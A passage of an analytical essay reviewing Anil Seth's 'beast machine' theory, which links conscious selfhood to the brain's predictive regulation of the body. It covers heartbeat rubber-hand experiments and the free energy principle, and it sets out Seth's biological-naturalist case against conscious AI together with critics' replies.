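This reasoning may imply too much, however. If experience followed the set point, a person at 36.4 °C should feel as warm as one at 37.0 °C, but people in that condition usually feel cold. Seth can answer that the chill comes from the lower-level estimate and the steady sense of self from the higher-level expectation. He would then have to say which levels people experience. Seth and Friston speculate that conscious experience is associated with the higher levels, which would explain the stable sense of self better than the chill.

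With the phrase "beast machine", Seth reverses Descartes's argument. Descartes held that animals lacked conscious minds because they were machines of flesh, while humans also had rational minds. Seth agrees that humans are beast machines, in the sense that they are self-regulating bodies, but he thinks this is why they are conscious selves, and that reason and language are later additions.

Seth and Tsakiris also made the broader claim that perception in general is an extension of the need to stay alive, according to the highlights of their paper reproduced by Bownds (2018) in *Being a Beast Machine*. This is plausible as a claim about evolution, since an animal that misjudged its surroundings would not regulate its body for long. But the origin of an ability doesn't settle what it depends on now. For example, feathers probably evolved for warmth before any animal flew with them, but flight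 doesn't depend on keeping warm.

### A hand that pulses with the heart

The best-known Sussex experiment on these ideas adapts the rubber-hand illusion. In the original version, an experimenter brushes a participant's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand. If the strokes are in time with each other, most people soon feel as if the rubber hand were their own, but the illusion usually fails if they are not.

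Keisuke Suzuki led a study with Seth, Critchley and colleagues, *Multisensory integration across exteroceptive and interoceptive domains modulates self-experience* (2013), that used the participant's heartbeat in place of the brushes in the rubber hand illusion. Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual version of their own hand while the real one was hidden (University of Sussex, *Heart in your hand?*, 2013). The virtual hand pulsed to red and back, either in time or out of time with their heart. When the pulses were in time, people felt more ownership of the virtual hand, and their sense of where their real hand lay moved further towards it. Vabba, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *The Vagus Nerve as a Gateway to Body Ownership*, give the size of the effect on perceived hand location as 0.59 standard deviations, which is moderate.

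In the same year, *Turning Body and Self Inside Out* (2013) reported a similar result for the whole body. Participants identified more with a virtual body when its outline flashed in time with their heartbeat.

Later results have been mixed. Vabba and colleagues, who included Suzuki and Critchley, tested the effects of both touch and heartbeats in 27 people. In each trial, participants spent two minutes watching brush strokes or flashes on a virtual hand 19 cm to the left of their real one. In one visit, they received a mild current to a part of the ear supplied by the vagus nerve, which carries signals from many internal organs to the brain. In the other, the current went to the earlobe, which the nerve doesn't reach. During this sham stimulation, matching touch raised ownership ratings from 4.2 to 5.3 on a scale of 0 to 6, while matching heartbeats hardly changed them (the averages were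 4.7 and 4.8). The heartbeat did shift the felt position of the hand during sham stimulation, but not when the current reached the vagus nerve.

In a preregistered study, *With hand on heart* (2024), experimenters tapped participants' fingers at different points in the heartbeat. The rubber hand illusion appeared when the taps on the real and rubber hands matched, but their timing relative to the heartbeat made no significant difference. For faces, *Not That Heart-Stopping After All* found no stronger illusion when flashes matched the heartbeat, although another group later reported one.

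The heartbeat effect is therefore less reliable than the original illusion, and it is unclear how far it depends on interoception. Vabba and colleagues mention that people may feel their pulse in their fingers and match that sensation to the flashes. The brain would then be combining sight with something close to touch.

Even a reliable effect would support only part of the theory. It would show that signals from inside the body help determine which hand feels like one's own. But the hand is an object people see in front of them, and Seth holds that the deepest form of selfhood is more basic than identifying with a particular body. The experiment also did not test whether *regulating* the heart contributes to the experience, since participants only watched a display of its beats.

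### Suggestion and heartbeat counting

Another challenge came from Seth's own centre. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (2020), Lush, Botan and colleagues, including Seth, argued that people may have the rubber-hand experience partly because the experiment leads them to expect it. Some people respond to suggestion with real changes in experience rather than faking them, even without hypnosis. The team calls this ability "phenomenological control".

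The team measured suggestibility in 353 people on a scale of 0 to 5, then gave them the ordinary version with brushes. Each extra point of suggestibility was associated with about 0.57 points more agreement, on a seven-point scale, that the illusion had occurred. Suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the variation in these reports and 2% of the variation in the felt position of the hand. To test whether expectations cause the illusion, the team had also told some participants to expect it from mismatched strokes. The instructions did not measurably change their expectations, so this part of the study failed.

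Ehrsson, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. They measured the illusion as the difference between matched and mismatched strokes and found that suggestibility did not predict it. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants reported the illusion. Among people who had received no special instructions, average agreement was 0.9 with matched strokes and −0.7 with mismatched ones. This difference of 1.6 points is larger than the 1.14 points that two extra points of suggestibility would produce (2 × 0.57).

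In their reply, Lush and Seth (2022) argued that this comparison doesn't remove the effect of expectation, because people already expect more from matched strokes. Highly suggestible people could meet that expectation by generating the experience, and others by giving the answer they think is wanted. Measuring the felt position of the hand may not help either, because people also expect the usual results on such indirect measures, as Lush, Seth and Zoltan Dienes found in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* (2021).

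Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, then added participants' ratings of their expectations to the analysis. The timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors, and expectations had very little influence.

Ehrsson's side has the stronger case, mainly because of other experiments that varied the delay between the strokes. The illusion weakens gradually as the delay grows and disappears beyond about 200 to 300 milliseconds, which fits how the brain combines sight and touch. Participants seem unlikely to expect that particular pattern. Lush and Seth reply that these finer measures might suffer from the same problem, but they acknowledge that nobody had tested this. Suggestion probably leads some people to report a stronger illusion, which is a reason for caution about small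 effects such as the one from the heartbeat. Experimenters could reduce the problem by checking whether people can tell if the flashes match their heartbeat, since those who can't tell have no basis for expecting different experiences.

Separate evidence came from Tsakiris, Tajadura and Costantini (2011), whose *Just a heartbeat away from one's body* reported that people who were worse at perceiving their own heartbeat had a stronger rubber-hand illusion. Seth took this to mean that their brains gave less weight to bodily prediction errors. Later studies have often failed to find the link. Vabba and colleagues did not find it, and Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida (2024), in *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion*, did not find it for the classic version of the illusion.

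The usual test may be part of the problem. Participants silently count their heartbeats over a short interval, and their score is one minus their proportional error. Someone whose heart beats 72 times a minute has 42 beats in 35 seconds. If they feel nothing but guess a rate of 70 a minute, they would report 41 beats and score 1 − 1/42, or 0.98. Experimenters can ask people to count only the beats they feel, but can't tell from the score whether they did. In another test, people judge whether tones match their heartbeat, and knowing their heart rate helps much less. Both tests also measure what people notice, whereas regulation mostly happens without anyone noticing, so a person could count heartbeats very badly and still have excellent control of blood pressure.

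### From regulation to experience

Even if the brain regulates the body by predicting it, that alone wouldn't explain why the process feels like anything. People don't feel their kidneys adjust the salt in their blood, or the small changes in their arteries that keep them from fainting. Thermostats presumably feel nothing either, although they correct errors in temperature and programmable ones even anticipate, by warming the house before anyone gets up.

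Seth argues that a brain has to integrate many signals to keep the organism alive. Running from a bear changes temperature, oxygen and blood sugar together, and the brain must find a course of action that keeps them all within limits. A thermostat, by contrast, controls one quantity, and its survival doesn't depend on getting it right. In a commentary, Seth (2016) accepted that selecting actions in a flexible, integrated way is a plausible function for consciousness, and argued that these actions should include internal ones, such as changes in heart rate.

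This gives a reason consciousness might be useful to an animal, but it doesn't explain why the same integration couldn't happen without consciousness. Seth and Friston left open what makes an interoceptive prediction conscious. Bacteria and plants also keep themselves within viable limits, and Seth admits he hasn't said what separates conscious living things from the rest.

*From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) points out that the brain keeps regulating the body in anticipation of its needs during dreamless sleep, when people apparently feel nothing. The 2018 account doesn't distinguish this from regulation that a person feels. The 2026 paper proposes that conscious regulation also involves adjusting the precision assigned to prediction errors about the body from moment to moment, and having a model of oneself that covers the future and the likely results of different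 actions.

That is a testable suggestion, but it changes the theory. If flexible planning explains the difference between a waking person and a sleeping one, then bodily regulation is at most a necessary condition for consciousness. Seth could accept this and still hold that no system without a living body could be conscious, but he would need a further argument, because the comparison with sleep doesn't support that claim.

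Conditions that disturb bodily perception offer another kind of evidence. Seth and Friston discuss a speculative account of depression in which illness makes signals from the body noisy, so the brain relies more on its predictions, regulation gets worse, and the person feels exhausted. They also describe a study in which autistic people did worse than others on heartbeat tests but rated their own bodily awareness more highly. In both groups, people whose self-ratings exceeded their test performance by more tended to be more anxious. Another study linked unusual interoception to difficulty identifying one's emotions, which often accompanies autism, rather than to autism itself.

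These findings connect interoception with emotion, but they are less informative about the basic feeling of being a body. Depersonalisation is more relevant to that feeling, because people with this condition feel detached from themselves. *Losing Ourselves* explains it in terms of the same predictive control of the body. However, it is difficult to tell whether faulty regulation causes the detachment or accompanies it.

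Patients who lose signals from the body do not provide a decisive test of Seth's theory, because he identifies experience with predictions, and a brain could go on predicting a heartbeat that it no longer sensed. If such a patient still felt like an embodied self, Seth could say that the predictions had survived. A decisive test would have to disrupt the predictions themselves, and researchers would first need a way to measure them.

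## From the living body to claims about conscious AI

In April 2025 Seth published an article online that applied his theory to artificial intelligence. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in September 2026. Seth answered other researchers' commentaries on it in *The Stuff Matters*. He defends *biological naturalism*, by which he means the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term for a somewhat different view. Seth doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based, but he thinks a conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense.

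Seth's main target is *computational functionalism*, the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. In the article, he gives reasons to doubt that view and argues for connecting consciousness with life.

### From prediction to living material

The positive argument has five steps:

1. Conscious experience consists of the brain's predictions.
2. The brain predicts chiefly in order to regulate the body.
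3. This regulation extends down to single cells, which maintain themselves.
4. The free energy principle shows that a cell's self-maintenance and the brain's inference are the same kind of process.
5. So in a living system, nobody can separate the predictive process from the material that carries it out.

The first two steps are the controlled hallucination and the beast machine, and any doubts about those views carry over to this argument.

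The third step relies on neurons being living cells with their own needs. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who found that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Such a spike both signals to other neurons and protects the cell that produced it.

Cells also rebuild themselves. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the term *autopoiesis* for the way a living system continually produces its own components and boundary. The chemical reactions inside a cell produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the molecules together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, and people have to build and repair the factory.

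The fourth step depends on Karl Friston's free energy principle, which starts from the fact that a body can survive in only a few of the states its matter could take. As Seth puts it, there are "many more ways of being mush than there are of being alive". To survive, an organism must keep returning to those states, so most of its sensory signals must be probable for that kind of organism. *Surprisal* measures how improbable a signal is (the negative logarithm of its probability). Its long-run average is entropy, a measure of disorder.

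An organism usually can't calculate surprisal, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the signal. What it can calculate, from its signals and its generative model, is *variational free energy*:

free energy = surprisal + the mismatch between the current guess and the best possible one

The mismatch is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. Reducing free energy therefore lowers the ceiling on surprisal.

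The earlier example of judging distance shows how this works. The brain expected an object at 20 cm, with a precision of 0.25, and the senses put it at 26 cm, with a precision of 0.5. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped, the free energy of a guess *x*, leaving out constants, is half the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its precision:

F = ½ × [0.25 × (*x* − 20)² + 0.5 × (26 − *x*)²]

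A guess of 20 cm gives a free energy of 9, and a guess of 26 cm gives 4.5. The lowest value is 3, at 24 cm, the same best guess as before. This 3 is the surprisal of the signal itself (again without constants), so no better guess can remove it. But action can remove it: if the hand moves the object to 20 cm, both errors disappear and the free energy falls to 0. A cold animal reduces its free energy in the same way when it shivers.

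Seth then connects variational free energy with metabolism. In thermodynamics, "free energy" is the energy available to do work, and living things get it from food. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information always uses at least a minimum amount of energy, so inference requires energy. Sengupta and colleagues (2013) also argued that minimizing variational free energy makes a system metabolically efficient, roughly because a brain that predicts well needs fewer energy-intensive changes of state. Seth suggests that the two kinds of free energy are in some physical sense the same, though he notes that researchers still disagree about what this means.

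The attempt to connect inference with life through free energy looks like the weakest step. Variational free energy is calculated from probabilities, while thermodynamic free energy is an amount of energy, and a link between them doesn't make them identical. Landauer's limit also applies to computer chips, so it doesn't connect inference with life in particular. And if the free energy principle covers everything that persists, it can't separate living things from the rest, so the argument has to rely on autopoiesis for that.

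### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Seth draws two conclusions from this argument. The modest one is that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living organisms. It depends on little more than the first two steps. For example, if emotions feel good or bad because they help regulate a body, we can't explain them without considering the body. Seth calls this conclusion the easiest to defend, though it still assumes that predictive processing is a useful framework.

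The strong conclusion, that consciousness requires life, doesn't follow even if all five steps are correct, because the steps describe how living systems work and don't rule out other ways of being conscious. A heart's pumping also depends on living muscle cells that maintain themselves, but a mechanical pump can move blood. Seth could answer that consciousness is more like digestion, which by definition involves real food and real chemistry. The two sides disagree about which comparison is right.

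Seth gives two more reasons for the strong conclusion. The first is that if features of life explain features of experience, a necessary connection between them becomes more plausible. This is reasonable, but the connection would have to explain why some living things are conscious and others aren't, and Seth leaves that question open. The second is that every conscious system we know of is alive. But every one is also carbon-based, and Seth doesn't think consciousness requires carbon.

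In January 2026 Seth presented the case to general readers in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won a Berggruen essay prize, according to Gardels in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Gardels quotes Seth describing what he has found as "the glimmers of an explanatory connection between life and consciousness". That description fits the modest conclusion but is much weaker than the strong one.

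### Doubts that don't need the theory

Much of what Seth writes about AI would still hold if the beast machine view were false. He argues that people are biased toward seeing consciousness in AI. We know that we are conscious and think of ourselves as intelligent, so we assume that the two go together, and we are especially ready to see a mind behind fluent language.

He also argues that computational functionalism is an assumption many people no longer question. A digital computation depends only on the order of its steps, whereas brains may also depend on exact timing, electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells.

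In a well-known thought experiment used to argue the other side, someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour would never change, so it seems odd that their consciousness would fade. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, since consciousness would change if it depended on the material. Seth adds that an exact silicon replacement may be impossible. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals by passing straight through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places.

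Simulating a brain might not produce consciousness either, just as simulating the weather doesn't make anything wet inside the computer. Seth accepts that this comparison has a limit. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding is a computation. The comparison therefore shows that a simulated brain would be *guaranteed* to be conscious only if computational functionalism were true.

Seth is also interested in an argument that is compatible with the view that the mind is computational. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so that the same program gives the same result on any machine, and they use energy to correct errors and keep it that way. Brains use so little energy that they may not work like this. Their computations would then be inseparable from the particular brain that performs them, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal" computation.

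These arguments make conscious AI less certain without showing that it is impossible. Seth sets out five possibilities:

| What consciousness depends on | What a conscious AI would need |
|---|---|
| Computation, which produces consciousness as intelligence increases | Greater intelligence |
| Particular computations described by a theory of consciousness | Engineers who build those computations in |
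| Computations that only some materials can carry out | Suitable hardware, perhaps modelled on neurons |
| Processes that are not computations, such as continuous fields | A material that supports those processes |
| The living material itself | To be alive |

His own argument leads him towards the last row, but his doubts about computational functionalism are compatible with any of the last three.

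*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), published in Nature in October, concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. But Seth, Block and Tononi hold different theories. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a conscious experience is identical to a certain kind of physical cause-and-effect structure. On this theory, a network whose signals only travel forwards would have no consciousness, while one with the right physical feedback would have some, whatever it was made of. Seth writes that if this theory is right, there is "nothing special about life". Tononi could therefore accept a conscious machine that was not alive, which the strong form of biological naturalism rules out. The article shows that people can doubt AI consciousness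 for different reasons, and it lends no particular support to the beast machine theory.

### Language models also predict

Predictive processing looks like an algorithm, and companies train language models to predict the next piece of a text, adjusting them to reduce their errors. If experience consists of predictions, it is unclear why a language model wouldn't have any experience. One reader commenting on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* argues that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should consider conscious language models more likely.

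Seth answers that predictive processing in organisms is a continuous physical process that depends on living material. Software can simulate that process, but he calls the resulting algorithms "pale shadows" of it. He also thinks the link with the free energy principle supports the strong reading of controlled hallucination, on which experiences consist of the brain's best guesses.

This answer depends heavily on the fourth step of his argument. Continuity can't be enough for consciousness, because engineers could build an analogue circuit whose voltages settle smoothly on the best guess, and few people would expect it to feel anything. Seth can reply that the circuit doesn't maintain itself, but then his explanation relies on self-maintenance and no longer on prediction.

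The beast machine view suggests a better answer, based on what the system predicts. A language model predicts text, and its survival doesn't depend on getting the text right. It has nothing like the instrumental inference that, for Seth, underlies the feeling of being a self. Someone who accepts his theory therefore seems to have a good reason to doubt that chatbots have that feeling. This reason doesn't cover robots, because Seth allows that a robot with real needs for energy and repair could have a non-biological form of allostasis. Such a robot would differ from an animal only in lacking autopoiesis.

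He also objects to saying that chatbots "hallucinate" when they produce falsehoods. In people, a hallucination is an experience, so the word suggests that chatbots have experiences too. He prefers "confabulate", which in people means making things up without realizing it, because it describes what a system does, whether or not the system feels anything. The distinction is especially important to Seth because readers who know his phrase "controlled hallucination" might otherwise conclude that chatbots and people are doing the same thing.

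### Do animals act in order to predict?

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth is wrong to base it on prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he accepts that animals may perceive by correcting their best guesses, but rejects the more ambitious idea that they act to make their sensory signals predictable.

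A familiar objection to that idea, called the "dark room", is that an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise could find a dark room and stay there. In *Being You*, Seth replied that living things have to let some things change to keep others the same. An animal that never left the room would starve, which would take its body far from the state the animal expects.

Godfrey-Smith designed his new example to avoid this reply. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in his den, catching whatever passes. His body is fine there, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out into an uncertain world to mate. Males that always avoid surprise will leave no offspring. Reproduction doesn't keep anything the same, so the need to regulate the body doesn't explain why he leaves.

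Corals are an even harder case. Some release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and fertilization depends on neighbouring corals doing the same at the same time. A coral that gets the timing right receives no feedback, so its success can't make its later signals more predictable.

Someone might reply that the prediction belongs to the population, because genes for good timing become more common. Godfrey-Smith answers that "prediction" is then only a metaphor, and that this leaves the behaviour of individual animals unexplained. A defender of Seth could instead treat every goal as a prediction, as Seth already does with body temperature. The spider would then have a built-in expectation of mating, which staying at home would violate. This would save the theory in the spider's case but not the coral's, because the coral gets no signal to compare with its prediction.

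The objection seems right about action in general. It is compatible with biological naturalism, as Godfrey-Smith intends, and with the claim that animals *sometimes* predict in order to control their bodies. But it weakens Seth's argument from experience to the living cell, because that argument depends on prediction being what the brain and the cell have in common.

### Are the important properties unique to life?

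Other critics ask whether Seth has found anything that only living things have. Kleiner writes in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. For instance, analogue circuits change continuously, and electrical devices produce electromagnetic fields. Autopoiesis is a more promising candidate.

In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tests it with an imaginary robot that looks for sunlight to charge itself, monitors its parts for defects, orders replacements and snaps them into place. The robot runs on ordinary computers, but it seems to renew its own material and maintain its own boundary.

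Seth replied in *The Stuff Matters* that this robot relies on its environment for ready-made components. He allowed that a robot able to make its components from generic materials might truly be autopoietic, but said it would then be "considerably closer to a living system than any existing computer or robot".

Schwitzgebel answers that this is a difference of degree. People also take in some ready-made components, including vitamins and certain amino acids that the body can't produce. He suggests a spectrum from ordinary machines to living things, with "semi-biological" systems in the middle. Seth's reply is a good defence of the claim that present-day AI isn't autopoietic, but he doesn't say how much self-production consciousness would need, or why it would need any. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody has yet rigorously answered the second question, and this is the more serious gap.

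Research on unusual living things can also support either side. Seth describes xenobots, clusters of frog cells that the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues have studied. The cells organize themselves and behave in ways no one would expect from their evolutionary history. Seth thinks this suggests that living matter has capacities that computers lack. *Diverse Intelligence*, a response to his article, instead cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

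### Can experiments settle it?

The neuroscientist Steve Fleming and the philosopher Nick Shea argued in their commentary that experiments should decide whether mental functions need biological detail. They also found it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might need it while planning and imagination do not. Seth had partly anticipated this objection in his article, where he allows that some forms of intelligence may also be distinctively biological. He singles out consciousness because he thinks that regulating a living body explains what experiences are like, and because an accurate enough imitation of intelligent behaviour may itself be intelligent.

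Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026) renewed the criticism in December, this time against the *Nature* article. Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Any ability an AI system turns out to have, including monitoring its own thinking, will therefore count as intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. Fleming objects that this settles the question of AI consciousness by argument instead of experiment.

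They could answer that evidence about what a system is made of, or how its parts affect one another, would still count. But scientists learned which brain processes matter for human consciousness largely by comparing what people can do and report when they are conscious of something with what they can do when they aren't. It would be strange to rely on evidence from behavior and reports in people but give it no weight in machines. It needs more care in machines, because a chatbot has learned from what people write about their experiences.

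Fleming also doubts that sorting things into "conscious" and "not conscious" will solve the problem. Like Seth, he thinks the history of biology suggests that consciousness has no single essence. But Seth also holds that there is a fact about whether any given system is conscious. If the different properties of consciousness can occur separately, some future machines might have only a few of them, and there might be no simple yes or no answer to whether those machines are conscious.

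Someone can reject Seth's argument without believing that today's chatbots are conscious. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, finds the argument inconclusive but warns against trusting what a chatbot says about its own consciousness, since developers train chatbots to play any role.

### If Seth is wrong

Seth describes his case as "not watertight" and writes that it "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". This uncertainty is one reason he opposes trying to create conscious AI for its own sake. A successful attempt could cause suffering on a large scale, possibly in forms people wouldn't recognize. Fleming suggests that moral status might depend on biological frailty and need instead of consciousness.

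Seth has another worry, which doesn't depend on his theory. He expects AI systems to seem conscious even to people who are sure that they aren't, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. People might then devote care and resources to machines that can't benefit from them, leaving less for the humans and other animals that can. Or they might learn to ignore what look like feelings, and become less sensitive to real ones.
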